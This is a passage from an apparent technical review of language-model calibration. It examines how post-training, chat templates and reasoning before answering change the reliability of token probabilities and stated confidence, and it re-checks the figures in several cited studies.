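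Their explanation for the difference starts with rare words. Imagine a model that has seen some token only once in training. If it happens to write that token, it has little idea how to continue, and everything after it gets worse. The chance of this happening depends on how common rare tokens are in the data. If the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, then the chance of writing a token seen only once falls with the number of training tokens m as

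m^(1/α − 1)

For the stories, α is about 1.11, which gives a predicted exponent of −0.10. For code, α is 1.5 and the predicted exponent is −0.33. Training on more prose keeps introducing new rare tokens almost as fast as the model learns the old ones. The predictions are fairly close to the measured exponents, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are too few to confirm the explanation.

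These findings are compatible with the near-perfect calibration on web text, even though the two studies share some models. A Qwen2.5 base model can be well calibrated on the next word of someone else's article and still drift out of calibration as it writes its own. This hardly matters for a short answer, but good calibration on single tokens is much less reassuring when the answer comes after a thousand tokens of generated text. Base models drift towards too little confidence, whereas the usual complaint about chat models is that they are overconfident.

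Post-training removes much of this excess entropy. Cao and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models had lower entropy than their base models but higher log loss on human text. In the largest models, tuning made entropy too low. Lowering the temperature also reduced entropy and increased log loss.

### Before and after post-training

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration comes from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which gave GPT-4's ECE on a subset of MMLU as 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after. The comparison had the advantage of using two versions of one model on the same questions. But OpenAI published no figures for the versions in between, so nobody outside the company could tell which part of post-training caused the increase.

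Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, made the same kind of comparison for six newer models. They also separated two things that usually change together, the post-training itself and the chat template (the markers that divide a conversation into the user's turns and the assistant's). To do so, they tested each post-trained model twice, once with a plain prompt and once with the template. The ECE figures on MMLU were as follows:

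| Model | Base, plain prompt | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training raised ECE by 0.131, and the template added another 0.027. Calibration worsened for every model at both steps, although accuracy improved by 3.7 and 1.1 percentage points, respectively.

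The researchers say these figures cover the probabilities of all four options, but the Brier scores reported alongside them don't fit that description. Gemma 3 4B with the template has a Brier score of 0.416, and with 58% accuracy, scoring all four options could not produce a score above 0.36. The figures make sense if they cover only the model's top answer, which would also make them easier to compare with those of other studies.

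In all three families in the table, the larger post-trained model has a lower ECE than the smaller one. Among the base models, the larger Llama and Qwen models are slightly better calibrated than the smaller ones, and the larger Gemma is worse. This evidence is limited because the table has only two sizes per family, and developers may post-train their small and large models differently. Still, the table doesn't suggest that scaling up harms calibration, even in chat models.

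Post-training harms calibration much more in some models than in others. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.05 in Llama 3.1 70B and by 0.36 in Gemma 3 4B. A user who knows only that a model was post-trained therefore can't tell how much to discount its probabilities.

### Which stage does the damage

Zhu and colleagues tried to separate the stages by doing the post-training themselves. They tuned LLaMA-7B on instructions for three passes through the data. One version was trained on Alpaca, a set of responses that an OpenAI model had generated from 175 seed tasks, and another on responses written by volunteers. They then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to the Alpaca version. RLHF normally rewards the responses that people prefer, but in this experiment GPT-4 ranked the responses.

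Instruction tuning caused most of the loss of calibration. Calibration generally got worse with each pass over the training data, and the Alpaca data worsened it more than the volunteers' responses, which were more varied. Reinforcement learning then made no significant difference. On this evidence, the loss comes from imitating example responses, and training on rewards does almost no harm.

In contrast, Nakkiran and colleagues compared versions of Mistral-7B and found that the loss of calibration came with preference training. Kadavath and colleagues also found severe miscalibration in models trained with RLHF, and attributed it to reinforcement learning concentrating the model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward.

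Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for their reinforcement learning, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. In their instruction-tuning experiments, LoRA prevented most of the damage to calibration. Calibration error often changed by only about 0.001 between passes with LoRA, while full training made it visibly worse. Their finding that RLHF does little further harm to calibration may therefore be partly due to LoRA. Their reinforcement learning also started from a model that three passes over Alpaca had already miscalibrated, so it had less calibration to lose.

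Alpaca is an unusually harsh test of instruction tuning, because repeated training on a small set of similar examples makes overfitting likely, and overfitting undoes the calibrating effect of cross-entropy. In the MMLU tests, the model trained on the volunteers' responses was better calibrated than the original LLaMA after one pass, but its calibration deteriorated later. This pattern fits overfitting much better than the idea that instruction tuning itself harms calibration.

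Another difference is that Zhu and colleagues measured the probability of a single token, while Nakkiran and colleagues measured semantic confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues can't settle the matter, because they used the finished models that developers released. They call the cause "instruction tuning", but use the term to mean post-training as a whole.

Both stages can probably do damage, and which does more depends on the data, the number of passes and how much training is allowed to change the model. A better experiment would take one base model, train all its parameters at every stage, and measure each version with both kinds of confidence. Until someone does that, the evidence that post-training in general causes the damage is stronger than the evidence that any one stage does.

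### Confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

The chat template adds little to the ECE of answer letters, but it matters more when researchers ask a chat model to judge an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question and one of its options as the proposed answer. The option appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. They then measured P(True), the probability the model assigns to the answer being true, and also asked for a percentage or a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high".

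All six models gave higher confidence to the answer in the assistant's turn. The average difference was 0.158 for P(True), 0.181 for percentages and 0.268 for phrases. Expected calibration error (ECE) was also worse, by 0.098 for P(True). The effect varied a lot between models. For P(True), the difference in confidence was 0.07 in Qwen3 30B and 0.31 in Gemma 3 4B.

The increase in confidence comes from where the answer appears, not from anything the model did to produce it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put all four options in the assistant's turn, one at a time, including options the model would never have chosen, so the increase can't be justified by the model having more reason to believe its own answers. Exactly one option is right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on how the model was asked, their sum averaged between 135% and 243% when the answers came from the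 user, and between 198% and 315% when they seemed to come from the model.

Wording may explain part of the difference. The prompt for percentages uses "your answer" in the assistant condition and "the answer" in the user condition. For this prompt at least, the conditions differ in more than the location of the answer, which the researchers treat as the only difference.

The same tendency appeared in tests without listed options, though not in every model. On GSM8K, the average gap in P(True) was 0.195, but for Gemma 3 27B it was only 0.022. Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with users, would have had the opposite effect, making the models more confident in the user's answers.

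Kadavath and colleagues point out that a language model ordinarily cannot tell which tokens it wrote. Their base models were still worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models, which suggests that a model's wrong answers are the ones it tends to rate as correct. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 0.5 for typical answers and was poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than discrimination.

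The P(True) results also show that a low ECE can mislead. When the base version of Gemma 3 4B judges the four options, its ECE is only 0.021, but its Brier score is 0.188. Since one option in four is right, giving every option a probability of 0.25 would score 0.1875, so the model's judgments are about as informative as that constant forecast. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B has a similar ECE of 0.027, but its Brier score is 0.099, so its judgments do separate right options from wrong ones.

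### Miscalibrated probabilities that still rank answers

Discrimination matters more than calibration to someone deciding whether to trust one answer over another. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut and colleagues studied discrimination in 15 chat models on multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the top option as the confidence signal. These probabilities were consistently miscalibrated, but in the models that did well on the questions, wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities than right ones.

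Across the models compared, the more accurate a model was, the better its probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, but accuracy had no correlation with calibration error. If that pattern holds, later chat models will have probabilities that are more useful for ranking answers but no more reliable as estimates of the chance that an answer is correct. This is nearly the opposite of the view that token probabilities become less useful as models improve. However, the evidence is limited to multiple-choice questions, where a single token gives the whole answer.

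Other measurements of chat models fit this account. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, report that Qwen-7B-Chat got 57.1% of its MMLU answers right, with an ECE of 0.141. Forecasting 0.571 for every answer would give no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.245. The model's uncorrected probabilities are badly calibrated but have a better Brier score, 0.215, which is only possible because they are higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones.

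Discrimination is not guaranteed, however. On TriviaQA, the same model had a Brier score of 0.311, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast equal to its accuracy would have scored. Calibration errors therefore raised the score by more than any discrimination between right and wrong answers lowered it, but a Brier score alone can't show whether there was any discrimination. A user who wants to rely on the probabilities to rank answers has to check that ranking on questions similar to the ones that matter.

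### Repairs and what they recover

The simplest repair is to adjust the token probabilities with a single temperature. Kadavath and colleagues chose a value of 2.5, which largely worked on three separate tests. Using one value for all three matters because fitting a temperature to each test could have hidden differences between them. But they called it a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature could repair.

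Xie and colleagues found such cases in other models. They fitted one temperature on a general set of instructions and responses, but it often made little difference when they tested it on MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. One reason is that most tokens in a conversational response, such as "the" and "of", have nothing to do with whether the answer is right, and a temperature fitted to all tokens mostly reflects these. Another is that some kinds of token may be far more overconfident than others.

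Their alternative, adaptive temperature scaling, chooses a new temperature for every token. A small added network predicts the temperature from the model's internal state just before the token. During training, the network learns to give more probability to the model's top choice when that choice is right, and to spread the probability evenly over the vocabulary when it is wrong. The original model and its ranking of the candidates for each token don't change, so accuracy stays the same.

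| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE, no repair | ECE, one temperature | ECE, adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, MMLU | 0.474 | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.592 | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.322 | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, MMLU | 0.571 | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.495 | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
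| Qwen-7B-Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.230 | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 |

The improvement is large in five of the six rows, even though the network had never seen questions from these tests. The exception is Qwen-7B-Chat on TriviaQA, which barely improved. The ECE of Llama-2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA fell by more than half, but its Brier score after the repair was 0.264. A constant forecast of 0.322, the model's accuracy, would have had a better score of 0.218. A user who knew only how often the model is right on these questions could therefore have made better forecasts than the repaired probabilities.

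Xie and colleagues also tested Llama-2-13B-Chat. Scaling with a single temperature lowered its ECE on TriviaQA from 0.150 to 0.065, almost as much as the adaptive method did. Before recalibration, this model had a lower ECE than the 7-billion-parameter version on all three tests, which is more evidence that size does not worsen calibration in chat models.

Other repairs change the model itself. For example, Xiao and colleagues restored much of the lost calibration by further training on correct letters, which requires labelled questions and access to the model's parameters.

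Yu and colleagues propose changing the reward, which would prevent the damage rather than repair it. Take again the question type where answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B the rest, and where a right-or-wrong reward pushes q, the share of responses that give A, to 1. Suppose instead that a set of responses earns 1 − (1 − q)² when A is right and 1 − q² when B is right. The expected reward is then

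0.7 × (1 − (1 − q)²) + 0.3 × (1 − q²)

This equals 0.70 at q = 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.79 at q = 0.7. Training on this reward would favour giving each answer in a share of responses that matches its chance of being right. The model would therefore learn to give the less likely answer 30% of the time, which is a drawback for anyone who samples one response and wants the best guess.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues improve calibration without any training by putting a chat model's answer in the user's turn when asking the model to judge it. This lowered the average ECE of P(True) on MMLU by 0.098. The method only works for judgments about a finished answer and does not change the probabilities with which the model wrote that answer.

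A single temperature cannot restore the differences between probabilities when training has pushed nearly all of them to 1. Adaptive scaling can sometimes do better because it uses the model's internal state, which may still contain information about uncertainty that the probabilities no longer show.

### What outsiders can check

Most of this evidence comes from models with published parameters, and little of it covers the newest commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine reports contained results from dozens of tests, but none gave a calibration figure. The review was meant as an illustration rather than a complete survey, but it shows how far developers have moved away from the practice of the GPT-4 report, which included one.

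Outsiders can fill this gap for six of the nine models (Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3), because the developers have released the parameters and anyone with enough computing power can calculate every token probability. For GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini, outsiders can get only the probabilities that the developer's interface returns. A developer can stop returning them at any time, or return them for only some models.

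The most recent measurement of a commercial model in these studies is of GPT-5.2. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reported its P(True), so OpenAI presumably still supplied the probabilities of at least some tokens. When the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, P(True) was 0.076 higher and ECE was 0.077 higher, both within the range of the open models. These results describe how the model judges an answer it is given. The effect of post-training on the probabilities of its own answers can't be measured, because there is no matching base version for comparison.

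Limited access to a model also restricts how users can correct its calibration. A user who can see the probabilities of the answer options can fit a single temperature using a few hundred questions with known answers. Adaptive scaling requires access to the model's internal states, and fine-tuning for calibration requires access to its parameters or a training service that supports that objective. Most people who use a chat model see only the text of the response.

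## Experiments in which the model reasons before answering

Most of the measurements so far used answers that the model gave straight away. Many current models write out their reasoning first, which changes what the probability of the answer tokens means.

### Where the uncertainty goes

Let r stand for a reasoning text that the model might write before its answer. The probability that the model ends up answering B is a sum over all such texts:

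P(B | question) = Σ P(r | question) × P(B | question, r)

Suppose 60% of the texts lead to B and 40% lead to A, and each text gives a probability of 0.99 to the answer it leads to and 0.01 to the other. Then

P(B | question) = 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598

and the probability of A is 0.402. Before it starts writing, the model is close to undecided. But a user who gets one response sees one text and one answer, and the answer's token probability is almost always 0.99, whether it is A or B. If B is correct, about 40% of the responses are wrong, and their token probabilities look just like those of the right ones.

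If a model reasons first and then gives its answer a probability of 0.99, that number measures how well the answer agrees with the reasoning. The model's uncertainty about the question is reflected in the probabilities of earlier tokens. For example, the model may have chosen between two readings of the question with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The token where it made that choice is hard to find among hundreds of others whose probabilities mostly reflect choices of wording.

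Semantic confidence would be about 0.6 here. The probability of each response's own answer would still average about 0.99, so that average would not reveal the split.

*CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to state their confidence, separates the chance that a model will solve a question, estimated before it reasons, from the chance that one particular answer is right:

P(correct | question, reasoning, answer)

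This resembles the token probability, P(answer | question, reasoning), but the two can differ greatly. If the reasoning contains a wrong step, the answer that follows from it can have a token probability of 0.99 and almost no chance of being right.

### Vision-language models with and without reasoning

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested the effect on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It used four models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, InternVL and Qwen families. Each model answered the same questions twice, once directly and once after reasoning step by step. Some questions came from Oxford-IIIT Pet, which asks for the breed of a cat or dog, so reasoning should help little there. Others came from OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge, MathVista, which requires several steps of maths, and MMMU-Pro-Vision, which contains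 expert-level questions.

The researchers compared three kinds of confidence. The answer probability is the product of the answer's token probabilities. The "yes" probability is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether it is confident in its answer. The researchers estimated the third kind, agreement, which is a form of semantic confidence, from ten sampled responses.

Their main measure of discrimination was the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). One discards answers in order, starting with the least confident, and tracks how fast the error rate falls. The PRR is 1 if all the wrong answers go first, 0 if the order is no better than random, and negative if it is worse. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the results without and with reasoning were as follows:

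| Test | Accuracy | PRR, answer probability | PRR, "yes" probability | PRR, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 79.3% → 76.2% | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.709 → 0.314 | 0.525 → 0.264 |
| OK-VQA | 55.9% → 52.1% | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.465 → 0.441 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 38.1% → 46.0% | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.380 → 0.409 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
| MathVista | 63.6% → 70.4% | 0.432 → 0.219 | 0.473 → 0.557 | 0.345 → 0.684 |

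With reasoning, the answer probability became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on all four tests, including the two where accuracy improved. The other three models showed the same pattern, so the PRR of the answer probability fell in all 16 comparisons. The PRR of agreement rose in 12 of them. The four exceptions were all on the pet-breed test, where agreement's PRR halved for Qwen3-VL-8B. Welch and colleagues call agreement reliable across all their datasets, but that overstates its reliability on the pet-breed test.

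Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version trained to reason without being asked, answered 80.3% of MathVista questions correctly. The PRR of its answer probability was only 0.011, so ranking its answers by probability was hardly better than ranking them at random. Agreement had a PRR of 0.767.

The answer probability also tended to become less well calibrated, with its ECE rising in 13 of the 16 comparisons, while the ECE of agreement fell in all 16. For Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, the ECE of the answer probability barely changed, from 0.214 to 0.224, although its PRR halved. Confidence and accuracy had both risen, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

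### Evidence that the reasoning text causes the inflation

In one example from Welch and colleagues, the correct answer was 2, but the model answered 3 both with and without reasoning. As the reasoning converged on 3, the probability of that answer rose well above its value without reasoning. On MathVista, the researchers measured the probability of the eventual answer at each point in the reasoning. It rose at nearly the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong.

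Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length doesn't explain the rise. How often the reasoning mentioned the answer mattered more. Answers mentioned more often had higher probabilities, even among wrong answers.

A masking experiment tested this directly on 3,900 OK-VQA questions where the reasoning mentioned the final answer. The researchers replaced every mention with a mask and recomputed the probability of the same answer. This raised the PRR from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the model's 0.498 on these questions without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

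Masking the answer helped much less on MathVista, where it raised the PRR from 0.115 to 0.200, compared with 0.522 without reasoning. It therefore recovered about a fifth of the loss, against more than nine tenths on OK-VQA. One would expect this if maths reasoning determines the answer without stating it. For example, "12 × 3 =" followed by a mask still makes 36 very likely. But random masking lowered the PRR to −0.032, which suggests that removing tokens also disrupted the reasoning. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for the mechanism on short factual answers and weaker evidence on maths.

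In a small further test, Welch and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B answer 200 random MathVista questions with reasoning, then reason further and answer again over several rounds, with all the earlier text kept in the conversation. They recorded the log-probability of each answer, which is zero when the probability is 1. A probability of 0.7 corresponds to −0.36, and 0.999 to −0.001. The first answers had log-probabilities clearly below zero, but after a single round the values moved close to zero and stayed there. According to the researchers, the model had become more likely to repeat its answer without becoming more accurate.

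This test is less informative than the masking experiment because the earlier answers stayed in the conversation along with the reasoning, so the model could have reached near-certainty by copying its last answer. The test shows how strongly a probability can depend on earlier text, but it can't separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the visible answers.

All these results come from questions about images, where a model can misread the picture and then reason confidently from the mistake. The sum over reasoning texts applies equally to text-only questions, but the effect may be larger or smaller. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), a study of text-only models, also suggests that the probability of a single answer token captures only a small part of a reasoning model's uncertainty. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were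 underconfident after reasoning, which does not conflict with this because they measured confidence by how often sampled answers agreed.

### When reasoning changes the answer

In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) try to derive the claim that longer reasoning makes a language model state more confidence than is justified. They assume that the model settles on an answer at the start and that everything it writes afterwards depends on that answer. Supporting text becomes more and more likely, so the reasoning looks increasingly consistent and the stated confidence rises. Whether the answer is right depends only on the starting choice, so under these assumptions longer reasoning raises confidence without changing accuracy.

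The conclusion depends on the answer being fixed at the start. Suppose a share w of the starting answers are wrong, reasoning corrects a share k of those, and it spoils a share b of the right ones. The final accuracy is

(1 − w)(1 − b) + wk

The derivation sets k and b to zero. If reasoning corrects enough answers, accuracy can rise faster than confidence, and overconfidence shrinks.

Their own experiment shows this. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions, used the prompt to vary how much it reasoned, and then asked it for a confidence between 0 and 1. Average confidence in the table below is their reported accuracy plus their reported overconfidence.

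| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.954 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Several approaches, with checking | 0.739 | 0.984 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

From the first row to the last, accuracy rose by 28 percentage points and confidence by only 3, so overconfidence halved. If both rows covered the same questions and reasoning made no right answers wrong, it corrected about 52% of the wrong ones. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models can revise their answers midway and that accuracy rose partly for this reason.

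The assumption does fit some questions. For example, when told that all A are B and all B are C, and asked whether all C are A, the model wrongly answered "yes" with a confidence of 1.0, both without reasoning and with a few sentences of it. Also as predicted, accuracy was lower and confidence slightly higher with step-by-step reasoning than with two or three sentences of reasoning.

The ECE column cannot be right if it describes the same answers as the other columns. ECE cannot be smaller than the difference between average confidence and average accuracy, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in that difference but not in ECE. The first row should therefore have an ECE of at least 0.493. This undermines the paper's main result, that calibration was worst with a small amount of reasoning. The sample is also weak, because only 574 of the 1,368 responses contained an answer and a confidence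 that the researchers could score, and the model may have left out a number more often when it was unsure.

### Verbalized confidence in reasoning models

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, prompted four reasoning models to give their confidence as a percentage. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, all now well behind the newest systems. The four models were generally overconfident, often giving confidence above 85% for wrong answers.

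The researchers varied the amount of reasoning for Claude and o3-mini only. On average across the tests, deeper reasoning made both models more accurate and better calibrated. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and ECE fell by 5.5% between the lowest and highest settings. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy rose only a little and ECE rose much more. This makes sense, since reasoning can help a model solve a physics problem but can't supply a date it never learned.

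Mei and colleagues also found that, on questions a model got wrong at every depth, ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the average stated confidence, and the rise means that both models became more confident in wrong answers. Overall calibration can still improve when this happens. For example, if a model's accuracy rises from 60% to 75% while its average confidence rises from 88% to 92%, its overconfidence falls from 28 to 17 points, even if its confidence on the questions it never gets right rises from 80% to 87%. The abstract's claim that reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning" is true for those questions and for SimpleQA, but not for the average.

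ECE can also improve because a model gets more answers right, even if its confidence is no more informative. A model that always states 90% has an ECE of 0.40 when it gets half its answers right and 0.10 when it gets 80% right. Mei and colleagues found that models tended to have a lower ECE on tests where they were more accurate. This correlation was perfect or nearly perfect for every model except Claude, for which it was weaker. To tell whether the confidence itself improved, researchers need a measure of discrimination.

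*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary instruction-tuned models with models trained for reasoning, either on long reasoning texts from a stronger model (distillation) or with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. All the models could reason before answering, so the comparison concerns training for reasoning. The table gives ECE and then AUROC for verbalized confidence on AIME competition maths, GPQA and SimpleQA.

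| Model | Training | AIME | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 0.752, 0.695 | 0.411, 0.603 | 0.623, 0.615 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 0.240, 0.813 | 0.217, 0.798 | 0.702, 0.611 |
| Skywork-32B | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 0.183, 0.928 | 0.174, 0.790 | 0.624, 0.615 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Instruction-tuned | 0.570, 0.798 | 0.354, 0.719 | 0.515, 0.695 |
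| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning | 0.136, 0.942 | 0.082, 0.793 | 0.324, 0.705 |

On maths and science, the reasoning models' confidence was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Higher accuracy can't explain all of this improvement. Skywork-32B solved 51.3% of the AIME problems, while the distilled model it was built on solved 65.7%, yet Skywork-32B had the lower ECE and the higher AUROC. Its ECE was 0.183, so its average confidence can't have been above about 0.70, and many of its answers must have had confidence well below 1.

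On SimpleQA, training for reasoning brought little or no improvement at 32 billion parameters, and distillation made calibration worse. The reasoning models also declined far fewer questions. On SimpleQA and a second factual test, the 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model left 2,492 questions unanswered, compared with 76 for the distilled model and 63 for Skywork. The two reasoning models got less than 4% of the extra questions they attempted right and were badly overconfident about them.

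Zeng and colleagues, like Welch and colleagues, found that longer reasoning went with lower confidence. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that deeper reasoning makes o3-mini more confident in its errors, because the comparisons differ. Within one reasoning setting, a model writes more on harder questions and is less confident about them. Comparing settings on the same questions shows the effect of extra reasoning on each question.

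A model's stated confidence may predict correctness even if it comes from something other than a judgment of correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, reasoning models stated their confidence and then chose whether to commit to the answer or abstain. Their stated confidence followed that choice more closely than it followed whether the answer was right. Such confidence could still have a high AUROC on maths if the answers a model commits to there are mostly right, but it would mislead on questions where the model commits to wrong answers.

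*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "token probability" for the probabilities of the digits in a stated confidence, which can be confused with the probabilities of the answer tokens. If the model gives 0.7 to the digit 9 and 0.3 to the digit 8 after "0.", the paper's formula gives 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.92. A training method called CalibSFT raised the AUROC of this measure from 0.836 to 0.877 on questions like those in training, and lowered its Brier score from 0.312 to 0.228 on other questions. These results show that verbalized confidence improved, but not whether the probabilities of the answer tokens did.

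### Training on rationales

In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of including reasoning in training examples. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, including maths, common-sense questions and sentiment analysis. For each task, one version learned from questions and answers alone, and another also learned to write a rationale, a short piece of reasoning, before the answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept only those that led to the right answer. They measured confidence as the share of ten sampled responses that agreed.

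Training with rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks but improved calibration on 12, compared with training on answers alone. On the five tasks where calibration improved most, four of them maths, the average ECE was 0.122 for the untrained model giving direct answers, 0.506 after training on answers alone and 0.059 after training with rationales. This is probably because a model trained only on maths answers tends to repeat the same guess in all ten samples, even when that guess is wrong. A model that works through the problem makes different mistakes in different samples, so its answers disagree more when it is unsure. These figures don't show that the token probability of each answer became more reliable, since the model could still assign a probability of 0.99 to the answer in every sample, even when the answers differ.

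Changes in calibration were closely related to changes in accuracy, with a correlation of 0.968 across tasks. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell by about 0.0075 for each percentage point of accuracy gained. If an overconfident model became one point more accurate without changing its confidence, ECE would fall by 0.01. Much of the improvement in calibration could therefore come from higher accuracy rather than from changes in confidence.

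To find out why rationales sometimes hurt accuracy, Zhu and colleagues replaced them with meaningless placeholder text of the same length. The harm disappeared, so it came from the content of the rationales rather than from the longer output. They then examined 100 questions that the model trained with rationales got wrong and the model trained on answers alone got right. In 57 cases the reasoning was illogical, in 23 it merely repeated the question, and in 18 it missed the point. In one of those 18, the rationale for a news item about a technology company postponing a conference focused on the business decision, so the model chose "Business" instead of "Science/Technology". Only 2 of the 100 errors were answers that contradicted sound reasoning.

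## Graded explanations: how often good reasons accompany right answers

Bad reasoning and wrong answers often occur together. When Zhu and colleagues examined 100 wrong answers, only 2 contradicted sound reasoning. But a sample of only wrong answers can't show how often right answers come with bad reasons. In 2022, Ye and Durrett graded the explanations for both right and wrong answers, but newer systems have long since replaced the models they tested.

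### False explanations as a warning sign

The study tested OPT, GPT-3, InstructGPT and text-davinci-002 on three sets of 250 questions. In a synthetic set, the models read short statements, such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", and had to say who hangs out with a student. In an adversarial version of HotpotQA, they needed facts from two paragraphs to answer each question, and the passage also included two misleading paragraphs. In the third set, e-SNLI, they had to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Each prompt included solved examples with explanations so that the models would write explanations too.

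Ye and Durrett had InstructGPT explain its reasoning before answering questions from HotpotQA, then graded the explanations by hand. They found that 62.0% of the answers were right and 79.6% of the explanations were factual, meaning that the passage supported them. In 80.0% of cases, a right answer came with a factual explanation or a wrong answer came with a nonfactual one.

These three percentages determine the count for every combination. Of the 250 answers, 155 were right, 199 had factual explanations, and 200 showed agreement, meaning they were either right with a factual explanation or wrong with a nonfactual one. There were 44 more factual explanations than right answers, so the other 50 must consist of 47 wrong answers with factual explanations and 3 right answers with nonfactual ones.

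| | Factual explanation | Nonfactual explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 152 | 3 | 155 |
| Wrong answer | 47 | 48 | 95 |
| Total | 199 | 51 | 250 |

A nonfactual explanation was a strong sign of a wrong answer, because 48 of the 51 (94%) came with one. A factual explanation was much weaker evidence of a right answer. Of the 199 answers with factual explanations, 152 (76%) were right, compared with 62% of all answers. The AUROC is 0.74, which for a yes-or-no signal like this is the average of the share of right answers that had a factual explanation (98%) and the share of wrong answers that had a nonfactual one (51%).

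The first two percentages depend on how often the model is right. Ye and Durrett deliberately made the set hard by balancing questions InstructGPT had got right with questions it had got wrong. Suppose the model were right 90% of the time and the shares of 98% and 51% stayed the same. Then 95% of answers with factual explanations would be right, but so would 26% of answers with nonfactual ones.

Consistency was less informative. The answer followed from the explanation in 91.2% of cases, and this grade agreed with correctness 68.4% of the time. The same arithmetic gives inconsistent explanations for 19 of the 95 wrong answers and 3 of the 155 right ones, for an AUROC of 0.59. An inconsistent explanation usually accompanied a wrong answer, but such explanations were too rare to catch most errors.

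Of the 95 wrong answers, 48 had nonfactual explanations and 19 had inconsistent ones, so at least 28 had explanations that were both factual and consistent. An explanation only had to match the passage to count as factual, and the passage included misleading paragraphs, so a model that took its facts from the wrong paragraph could give a factual, consistent explanation for a wrong answer.

On e-SNLI, 247 of InstructGPT's 250 explanations (98.8%) were consistent. Even if the other three had all accompanied wrong answers, consistency would have predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.52. Trusting only the answers with consistent explanations was no better than trusting every answer. Ye and Durrett did not grade factuality on this set because the explanations often rely on common sense that the two sentences neither support nor rule out.

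### Whether the answer or the explanation comes first

Simple rules could grade all four models' explanations on the synthetic questions, so we can compare giving the explanation first with giving the answer first. The table shows the share of answers that were right when the explanation was factual, then the share when it was nonfactual. These figures come from the same arithmetic as before. The entries for InstructGPT with the explanation first and text-davinci-002 with the answer first are approximate, because the published percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of answers.

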